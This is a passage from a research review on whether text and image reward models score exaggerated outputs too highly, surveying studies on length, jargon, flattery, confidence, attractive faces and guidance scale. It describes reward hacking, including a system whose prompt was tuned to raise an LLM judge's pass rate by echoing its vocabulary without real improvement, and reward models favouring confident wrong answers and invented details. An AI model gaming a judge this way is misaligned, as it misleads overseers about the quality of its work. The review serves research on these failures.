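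The reward models disagreed much more about which output was best. Two reward models that came from different copies of T5 picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings drifted further apart as a policy trained against one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The preference data determine how a reward model behaves on outputs like those in the data, but its behaviour elsewhere depends partly on chance. These models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, although the disagreement didn't go away as they got larger.

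If chance explains the gushing email, retraining the reward model with another seed might produce a winner that is curt, or about right. Extreme emails are rare in most training data, so the model's errors on them could be larger, and a search might often end up at one extreme or the other. But random errors would not systematically favour the extreme that matches the request, as over-reading requires.

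Eisenstein and colleagues also found systematic errors. After training, all the reward models in a group sometimes pushed outputs the same way, greatly amplifying slight preferences in the data. Summaries got longer when the goal was general quality and shorter when it was factual accuracy. Search can make a shared lean in the scores much more visible, but one of the other explanations is needed to account for why the lean exists.

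Shared errors are hard to detect or remove. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors, but shared errors remain. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the error variance, and averaging any number leaves at least half. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error every model makes can't be detected from the scores alone. If five reward models all score the email at 9 above the one at 5, either users want the 9 or all five models are wrong, and the scores fit both possibilities equally well. Only outside evidence, such as the users' own choices, can show which is true.

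Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scoring error can lie close to a policy's ordinary outputs, where a small change may be enough to exploit it. This corrects a common version of the search account, in which scores go wrong only when a policy has moved far from its starting point. The search also doesn't have to involve training. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate given by a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system got no more precise at identifying defects. Image services that automatically rewrite users' short prompts may run a similar risk. Lee, Millon and colleagues warn in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that a rewriter trained on image rewards can settle into one "high-reward house style".

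### Where the predictions differ

Reversing the request distinguishes over-reading from a fixed taste, but perhaps not from many readings. Suppose people ask for "a brisk reminder", and 80% want a warmth of 3 while 20% want a 0. Their average rating peaks at a warmth of 2.4, which is colder than most want. The error therefore changes direction when the request is reversed, just as it would if the reward model exaggerated.

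Human judgments can separate these two explanations if the judges are the people who made the requests. If the reward model over-reads requests, most of them will prefer a milder email to the one it scores highest. If it averages many readings, they will disagree about which email is better, and a faithful average will roughly predict how they split. Hired labelers are a poor substitute because the reward model may have been trained on the preferences of people like them.

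A test of the search account has to remove the search. Leaving the policy untrained isn't enough if the system still picks the best of 64 replies or tunes its prompt against the score. A researcher who writes an absurdly gushing email by hand has also done some of the searching, so a high score for that email doesn't show that the scores are wrong for ordinary replies.

Several of these causes may operate at once. For example, a gap in the training comparisons could make a reward model slightly favour warmth, and best-of-N sampling could then magnify that preference. The table shows the results expected from each cause alone.

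| Test | Over-reading | Fixed taste for warmth | Many readings | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request becomes more specific | Overshoot shrinks, because the request now states the amount | Overshoot shrinks but stays on the warm side | Overshoot disappears once everyone making the request wants the same amount | Little change, because a search can still find overrated replies |
| The user asks for less warmth instead of more | The top-scoring email is too cold | The top-scoring email is still too warm | Too cold for most people if a minority wants a very cold email | No consistent direction, and reward models trained with different seeds disagree |
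| The people who made the request judge the same pairs | Most choose the milder change | Most choose the cooler email, whichever way they asked the chatbot to go | They split, roughly as the scores predict | They agree with the scores on ordinary pairs but reject winners from a long search |
| Nobody trains a policy or selects outputs by score | The error remains | The error remains | The error remains | The error almost disappears |

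## Whether text scores rise past what people prefer

A researcher needs both a reward model's scores and people's choices for the same replies to tell whether the scores keep rising past what people prefer. Ordinary preference data are poorly suited to this because a longer reply usually differs from a shorter one in many other ways. Several groups have therefore made counterfactual pairs, which are two replies to the same request, edited to differ in a single quality.

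### Turning up one quality at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence on text in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because they made such pairs for five qualities and also asked people to judge them. They used 100 questions for each quality: length, structure (lists and numbered points), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For the first three, the questions were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

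GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of the quality, and then rewrote the result to have less. The study compares only the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In one example about exercise, "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the version with more jargon becomes "healthy blood pressure" in the plain version.

Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. Their developers had trained all four on the Skywork preference data. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers recruited the judges online, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the study was testing, so the human choices on vagueness deserve less trust.

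The study reports two measures for each quality:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s(more) > s(less)]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[s(more) > s(less)] − h|

Here s is the reward model's score, and the sums run over the N pairs. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the version with more of the quality scores higher and 0 otherwise. The term h equals 1 if most people preferred that version and 0 otherwise. Skew is therefore how often the reward model favours more of the quality, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority's. The table gives averages over the four reward models.

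| Quality | Reward models favoured more | People favoured more | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At most 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often | Over 50% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five qualities, which implies that the figure for length was at most 44%. The reward models favoured longer, vaguer and more technical replies clearly more often than people did. They favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often.

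Flattery is the closest of the five to the gushing email, so that last result counts against the idea that reward models always favour exaggeration. But Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the reply more agreeable without going "over the top", so the test included nothing like the email at warmth 9. They also tested three LLM judges (general language models prompted to compare two replies), which chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

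### How much of the disagreement is a lean towards more

The miscalibration figure counts both the pairs where the reward model favoured more of a feature and people favoured less, and the pairs where the reverse happened, so a high figure doesn't by itself mean that the model favours too much. The difference between the model's skew and people's skew shows which kind of error is more common, and by how much. The reward models favoured jargon in about 27 more pairs per hundred than people did, and they disagreed with people on at least 50. They must therefore have favoured jargon when people didn't in at least 38 pairs, and rejected it when people favoured it in at least 11. For flattery, the two kinds of error were nearly equal, at about 20 pairs each, so the models favoured flattery about as often as people did, even though they disagreed with people on about 40 pairs.

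People's votes were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The human judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, so the majority's choice on any one of those pairs is weak evidence of what people prefer, and even an excellent reward model would often have disagreed with it. Agreement was higher on jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). The gap in skew is more reliable than miscalibration here, because random votes on single pairs tend to cancel out over 90 or so pairs.

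A weakness of skew is that it counts a tiny difference in score the same as a huge one. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, labelers chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. If a reward model learned this rate exactly and had no other basis for telling two replies apart, it would score the structured one 0.64 higher every time. The Bradley-Terry formula correctly converts that difference into a 65.5% chance of winning, but the model's skew would be 100%.

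Accurate scores can therefore produce a higher skew than people's. But this can't explain the results for length and jargon. People usually chose the shorter and plainer replies, so accurate scores would have pushed the skew below the human figure, but the actual skew was well above it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each quality between two replies with the choice between them. Across the edited pairs, reward models moderately favoured more of these qualities (an average correlation of +0.36), while people very slightly favoured less (−0.12). The training data only partly explain this gap. When only one reply contained jargon, labelers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a weak preference, and the people who judged the edited pairs mostly rejected jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a quality more when it is the main difference between two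 replies.

### What two versions reveal about a peak

The study has only two versions of each reply, so it can't locate the level that the reward models score highest. It can sometimes show whether that level is above or below the midpoint between the two versions. Under the ideal point formula, if people choose the shorter reply and the reward model scores the longer one higher, people's ideal length is below the midpoint and the reward model's peak is above it. The overshoot is then positive, at least if both curves are symmetrical, but the study can't show how large it is.

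For structure, people and reward models mostly preferred the same, more structured version, so both peaks are above the midpoint. The peaks could still be far apart, because people might like one tidy list best while reward models might score a reply made up entirely of nested bullet points even higher. The miscalibration of 12.6% shows that people and reward models mostly agree about adding the amount of structure tested, but larger amounts were not tested.

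The questions limit the evidence more seriously. Someone who asks about the benefits of exercise hasn't asked for a longer or more technical answer. If a reward model favours jargon there, it has a fixed bias towards jargon, because the request expressed no preference about style that the model could exaggerate. A test for over-reading would have needed requests such as "explain this in a bit more detail", along with the opposite requests.

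An edit meant to change one feature of a reply can also change others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example for vagueness, the vague reply covers many topics under short labels, while the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models might have favoured the labels, since they strongly favoured structure elsewhere. Length is similarly hard to isolate, because making a reply longer usually adds some information.

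### Retraining on edited replies

If gaps in the training comparisons cause the lean, filling them should reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply showed a given quality and had GPT-4o add the quality to the losing reply. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per quality, sometimes adding examples from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

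| Quality | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed. The only clear gains were in vagueness and jargon. The reward models hadn't originally leaned towards more flattery or structure, and retraining made them favour too little of both.

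The correction for length was crude. It made the reward models switch to the shorter reply in about 15 more pairs per hundred, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points. If every switch was toward the shorter reply, about nine brought the models into agreement with people and six brought them into disagreement. People preferred the shorter reply in two thirds of pairs, so switching 15 pairs at random would have done about as well.

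The training pairs would lead one to expect this, because the reply with the added quality lost every time. The reward models could learn from these pairs that less is better, but had no examples where a user would want more. Retraining seems to have weakened one fixed bias by adding an opposite one. A reward model retrained this way might do worse on requests for longer or more technical answers, but the study didn't test this.

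Correcting one bias can also strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the score for each word or part of a word in the reply. The replies got shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change happened without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, so the steady RewardBench results don't rule out a similar side effect. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened.

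### Newer reward models and the opposite error

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems, where a correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, whatever its length. A language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, then padded the correct one to an average of 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

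| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older reward model didn't reliably score correct answers above wrong ones when their lengths were similar, but it strongly favoured padding. The four newer ones penalised padding so much that they more often scored a wrong answer higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers' efforts to remove the preference for long replies from the training data. The direction of a reward model's length error therefore depends on how its developers prepared the data, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to reward excess.

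These results could still fit with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested an earlier generation of Skywork models on everyday questions. Scores may also rise with length up to a point and fall when a reply is nearly three times as long as it needs to be. On the varied replies in RewardBench 2, longer replies tended to get higher scores from the four newer models, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. But that comparison mixes replies to different requests, and the longer replies may have been better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 replies to the same request, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Versions at 250 and 350 words would have shown whether scores peak in between.

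Chatbot Arena could provide a more natural test, because the people who vote there also wrote the requests. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a set of Arena pairs in which users voted against a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model can err on this set only by favouring the longer reply, so a fair test would also include pairs in which the longer reply won.

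#### Confidence and agreement

Fein and colleagues found a much more consistent preference for confident answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. When the answer was wrong, the hedged version should have scored higher, but the reward models usually scored the plain one higher. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of wrong answers to maths questions. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on one set of general knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging a correct answer also increased how often it lost to a wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

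The study didn't collect human judgements of these pairs, and many people may also prefer a direct answer, especially if they don't know it is wrong. The reward models' preference for confident answers is an error if they should reward honest uncertainty, but it may not be one if they should match what users would choose.

In another test from the same study, the reward models chose whether a label of low, medium or high confidence should follow a correct answer. This is one of the few tests to use more than two levels. Fein and colleagues report only the correlation between the favoured label and the reward model's ability to pick the right answer (0.35 at best), so the result doesn't show where the scores peak.

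They also tested whether a user's opinion affects the scores. They took questions that the reward model otherwise got right and added "I think the answer is…" followed by a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. This is closer to over-reading than the length tests are, because the request itself changed and the scores moved towards the answer it suggested. The user offered a tentative guess and presumably wanted the right answer. But agreeing with a wrong answer isn't a stronger form of giving the right one, so the test is weak evidence about requests that are vague about degree.

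#### Subtracting a taste from the score

Fein and colleagues could remove some of these leans without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, and its final layer combines them into a score. The researchers averaged h over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction, p. They then replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

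which removes whatever part of h points in the padding direction. If the final layer computes w·h, this changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). In effect, it cancels a fixed credit or charge for each unit of padding, whatever the request.

The correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%, with almost no change on short ones. It also removed most of the bias towards confidence. The success of such a simple subtraction suggests that these biases raise or lower scores by roughly the same amount for every request. The correction didn't work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, or caused other problems.

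### Searching for tastes nobody had thought of

The studies so far tested qualities that researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look at replies and their scores, suggest features that might raise the score, and refine the most promising suggestions over several rounds. They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which is the model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. They measure the strength of a bias towards a feature A as

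R(A) = average of [r(x, reply with A) − r(x, reply without A)]

where the average runs over requests x and over pairs of edited replies. Unlike skew, this takes account of the size of each difference. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the reply without it more often than not. Wang and colleagues used the judge because human judgments are costly. They print sample pairs so that readers can check its choices, but the LLM judges' liking for flattery in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues is a reason for caution.

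One of the largest biases was towards invented detail. The requests were about plausible events that never happened, such as a newspaper correction or a change to a video game. Adding specific but false details to the reply raised its score by 2.52 on average, with a margin of 0.51. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 93% chance that people would prefer the reply with invented details, but the LLM judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time.

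This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favour vagueness. A possible explanation is that both edits make a reply look fuller, one by covering more topics and the other by adding names and quotations. If so, the reward models favour replies that look helpful, rather than specificity or vagueness itself. Neither study tested this directly.

Adding showy features often does not raise a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues also checked seven kinds of formatting on 512 varied requests, and the reward model favoured bold text but not the other six, which included lists and emojis. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. An earlier study they cite found that a reward model gave lower scores to text with exclamation marks and emojis, which would count against the email that begins "Dearest Sam!!"

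Their search covered 20 topics, including drafting a workplace email. It found 17 candidate biases in seven topics, and 10 of them held up in the final test, but none of the 17 concerned emails. This is weak evidence against a bias toward warmth in emails, because the search was unlikely to find one. By default, the editing model was told to keep the length, style and tone of each reply the same. The search also started from features that already appeared in ordinary replies, so it could easily miss something that chatbots rarely write.

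The reward model favoured some features that had nothing to do with any quality a user might want. On political questions, for example, it favoured replies with three spaces between words. The search found this preference by chance, after one sampled reply contained a typing error. Odd preferences like this fit the search explanation better than the over-reading one, because a request for a friendlier or longer reply gives no reason to add extra spaces.

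#### When each choice is right but the total is too much

A reward model could also match people's choices on every pair and still encourage too much of something. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. It appeared about 0.13 times per thousand words in 2019 and 0.99 in 2026. They found that open reward models favour the phrase, as do the raters behind several preference datasets.

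Two experienced reviewers found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which ones, but about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that people comparing two replies credit the phrase once, and that the comparison can't capture the annoyance of reading it repeatedly. The same could apply to warmth. A colleague might enjoy one email that praises their careful work and grow tired of praise in every email, but a labeler who compares two versions of a single email would not see the repetition.

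### Judging style when both texts are competent

Tone and style are matters of taste, and reward models may be much worse at these than at spotting mistakes. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators graded each text from 0 to 3, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three agreed on which text was better and the grades differed by at least one point.

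Four conventional reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, but the models varied. RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model from the mitochondria example, reached 62.6% in English, which is far too high to be luck over 1,200 pairs. Another of the four was built for mathematics, and its English results in each genre are almost identical to those of a much larger Skywork model. This may be a copying error, but leaving out either set of results would change the average by less than a point.

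Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The best of the three scored 81.8% in English, and the three averaged about 65% across both languages. General LLM judges, some of which also reason before they answer, averaged only 53.9%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference.

A reward model that is close to guessing about style will often score the wrong email highest, but its errors needn't favour the more intense one. The annotators reserved their top grade for creative texts with "stylistic flair", and gave a 2 to competent but predictable ones. If reward models generally scored dramatic writing much higher, they might agree with these grades fairly often, at least where flair and drama go together. Ying and colleagues didn't measure drama or any other quality separately, and the annotators hadn't written the requests. Their results show that conventional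 reward models are unreliable at scoring style, but not whether the errors tend to favour writing that is too dramatic or too restrained.

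## Whether image scores rise past what the prompt asked for

Testing a reward model for overshoot requires several versions of an output that differ only in how strongly they show one quality. This is easier with pictures than with prose, because editing software can adjust a single attribute in small steps. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) did this with faces in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, the closest study so far to a direct test.

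They took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "young", "pale skin" and "attractive". An editing model changed each attribute separately by four random amounts between −0.5 and 0.5, which produced 16,000 images. Seven models then scored the images, with the caption "a photo of a face" for those that needed one. The table shows how closely the scores followed the attractiveness edits, measured as a correlation where 1 is a perfect straight-line rise and 0 is no straight-line relationship.

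| Scoring model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |
| LAION Aesthetics | At most 0.31 in either direction | Below 5th |
| CLIP | At most 0.27 in either direction | Below 5th |

The first five are reward models, and the last two are controls that didn't learn from people's choices between images. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, and several of the reward models started out as copies of it, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the preference data. The evidence for this is weaker for ImageReward, whose correlation is no higher than the limit for LAION Aesthetics.

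These correlations don't show that the scores keep rising. Suppose a score follows a parabola that peaks at an edit of +0.1, only slightly more attractive than the original photograph. If the edits are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, the correlation is still 0.61, because more edits fall below the peak than above it. A plot of score against edit strength would show whether the scores peak, but the study gives only correlations for the edited faces.

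The editing model may also have changed other things, such as skin texture or apparent age, so Mannering and colleagues tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3 because it was the only one of the five whose training data included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the attractiveness labels in CelebA-HQ and the beauty ratings in a second set of faces. Attractiveness predicted the score better than any other CelebA-HQ attribute, so the preference is not just a side effect of the editing.

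### What the caption changes

Mannering and colleagues repeated the test on edited faces under four conditions: no caption, "a photo of a face", a template that named the edited attribute, and a detailed description of each image written by Google's Gemma 4. The detailed descriptions tended to weaken the preference for attractive faces. They eliminated it in ImageReward, but in the other four reward models it persisted under all four conditions.

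Attractive faces scored higher both under the vague caption "A photo of a face" and with no caption. A fixed preference for attractive faces explains both results. Over-reading could explain only the first, if the reward model treated the caption as a request for a flattering portrait, because without a caption there is no request to exaggerate. ImageReward fits over-reading better, since its preference disappeared when the caption gave more detail.

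The results for detailed captions are hard to interpret. Each image was scored against its own caption, so differences between captions may have hidden part of the preference. The study also didn't record how attractive people wanted the faces to be, so it can't measure how far the preference went beyond what they wanted.

### A preference that people share

If people like attractive faces as much as the reward models do, the scores may accurately predict what people would choose. To test this, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", and then rated how attractive each face was. Participants believed AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real photographs, which should have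 been about equally realistic.

People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when judging quality (p = 0.0018) and when judging by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). By the standards they had been given, this was a mistake only when they were judging quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

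The labelers' instructions might explain why ImageReward has the weakest preference. Its labelers ranked images by how well they matched the text, by fidelity and by harmlessness, while the people whose choices trained PickScore clicked the image they preferred. But ImageReward also differs from the others in other ways, so one model isn't enough to show that the instructions are the cause.

The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They matched generated faces averaging 67.9 out of 100 for attractiveness against real faces averaging 34.1. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, averaging 63.5 against 53.7, they led by only 12 points. Mannering and colleagues chose these match-ups to show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, not to measure how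 much it distorts existing ones.

### Asking for an unattractive face

The prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", like the request for a less friendly email, can separate over-reading from a fixed taste. Only a fixed taste for beauty would lead to higher scores for faces that are too attractive for the prompt.

Mannering and colleagues gave this prompt to three image generators and used ReNO, which adjusts the random noise a generator starts from to raise the finished image's score. The reward model was HPSv2.1. A separate model, trained on attractiveness labels, rated the faces from 0 to 1. Over 20 steps, PixArt-alpha's average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The rating model agrees with people's yes-or-no labels only 81% of the time, so the exact figures are rough, but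 PixArt-alpha's increase is too large to be explained by rating errors.

A smaller run with PixArt-alpha used prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, with 100 images for each. Over 50 optimisation steps, attractiveness rose for all three prompts, as would be expected from a fixed taste. The optimisation also changed 61 of the 300 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

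Other biases can emerge in the same way. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also used ReNO, and found that optimising images for higher HPS or ImageReward scores turned people of various races White. ImageReward may favour attractive faces less than the other reward models do, but its scoring of faces isn't neutral.

Mannering and colleagues also trained two generators against reward models, one against HPSv2.1 and the other against PickScore. The average attractiveness of the generated faces rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

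A simple correction removed most of the preference for attractive faces. The researchers added a term β₀A + β₁ to each score, where A is the face's predicted attractiveness, and fitted the two constants so that the corrected score depended on A as little as possible. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. But none of the prompts mentioned attractiveness. The same correction would lower the right image's score when a user asks for an attractive face, because β₀ doesn't depend on the request.

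### Prompts for unpleasant pictures

ReNO searches for high scores, so the search itself could explain part of its results. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by having reward models choose between finished pictures. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and had a language model add two to four qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

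The reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large Qwen model picked the picture that better fitted that prompt, and its choices closely matched people's. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with Qwen, excluding ties.

| Scoring model | Agreed with Qwen |
|---|---|
| BLIP (image-text matching) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (image-text matching) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
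| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 scored below chance, usually choosing the conventional picture. HPSv2.1 scored only slightly above chance, but CLIP, the model it was built from, did well. This suggests that the prompts weren't too hard to interpret and that training on preferences caused the failure. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, which agreed with Qwen 85.3% of the time, so not all reward models strongly favour conventional pictures.

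A reward model that favours exaggerated readings of requests should do well on this test, because the picture with poor lighting goes further in the requested direction than the ordinary one. HPSv3's result is therefore strong evidence of a fixed preference. PickScore's result doesn't rule out a bias towards exaggerated readings, since the test had no third picture much darker than the prompt implied.

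In a narrower test on emotions, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then edited the expressions to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. ImageReward was near chance on anger and fear but scored the sad face higher 77% of the time.

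Real photographs gave a similar result. The researchers collected 2,928 pictures from photography sites in which blur, grain or harsh exposure appeared to be deliberate. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the style. When HPSv3 scored both pictures against a caption that asked for the style, it still gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate damaged or ageing film. The two pictures differed in more than style. However, HPSv3 is unlikely to have penalised the photographs just for being real, because its developers had included real photographs in its training data as examples of high quality.

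About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than the pictures from most modern generators. This finding is less persuasive because the paintings and the generated pictures had different captions, so their scores aren't comparable.

#### The same taste in a trained generator

DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux Dev, trained further to score well on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Guo and colleagues found that when they asked DanceFlux for unconventional qualities, about 64% of the images fitted the request no better than its ordinary picture did. They also gave both generators prompts describing 30 neutral scenes, with one of four emotions filled in, and used BLIP to measure how clearly each face showed the emotion.

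| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |

DanceFlux's angry faces became less angry after the training, which fits a fixed bias towards cheerful faces. If it had learned to exaggerate whatever the user asked for, its angry faces should have become angrier. Testing only requests for happy faces might have led someone to conclude that the training had taught it to exaggerate emotions.

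Training against a different reward model, PickScore, did less damage. It made a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produce more conventionally attractive pictures, but Guo and colleagues found no significant fall in how often the model followed the unconventional prompts.

### Colour, brightness and detail

Image generators have a setting that works much like a dial for exaggeration. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the predictions:

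prediction used = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number ω is called the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the generator uses its prediction with the prompt and doesn't adjust it, and at higher values it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Very high values produce garish colours and visible flaws.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) tested how scores change with this setting, using 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and the generator Stable Diffusion XL. HPSv2 and ImageReward gave higher scores as ω rose from 5.5 to 20, even though the paper describes the pictures as getting worse at the top of that range. PickScore and the LAION Aesthetics predictor didn't follow this pattern. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPSv2 gave these scores:

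| Guidance scale | HPSv2 score | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 | |
| 10 | 32.23 | +0.78 |
| 15 | 32.57 | +0.34 |
| 20 | 32.60 | +0.03 |

This image evidence comes closest to showing over-reading, because the picture that pushes the prompt's effect furthest gets the highest score. But the score almost levels off, so in this example HPSv2 doesn't penalise the excess but gives little extra credit for it.

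A fixed taste for strong colours would produce the same result, because a higher guidance scale also makes colours more saturated. *Guidance Matters* suggests that both a closer match to the prompt and people's liking for colourful pictures are involved. Prompts for faded or muted pictures could separate the two explanations, because following those prompts more strongly should remove colour. The study doesn't report results for such prompts separately, and it didn't ask people which guidance scale they preferred for each picture.

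*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black and white one, although the prompt asked for a scene in the style of black and white film. This suggests that HPSv3 favours certain qualities whatever the prompt asks for, but it is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem.

#### Reward models with opposite tastes

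Reward models differ in how much they favour vivid pictures. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 ways to fill the gap, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator to prefer the best. Generators trained on HPSv2's choices tended to produce bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while those trained on PickScore's choices produced dimmer, plainer, more muted ones.

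Whether these tastes did any harm depended on the generator. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training with HPSv2 made them unnaturally so. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plain, and the same training improved them. GPT-4's ratings on the benchmark BrushBench show the difference:

| Generator | Before training | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet (vivid) | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
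| FLUX.1 Fill (plain) | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

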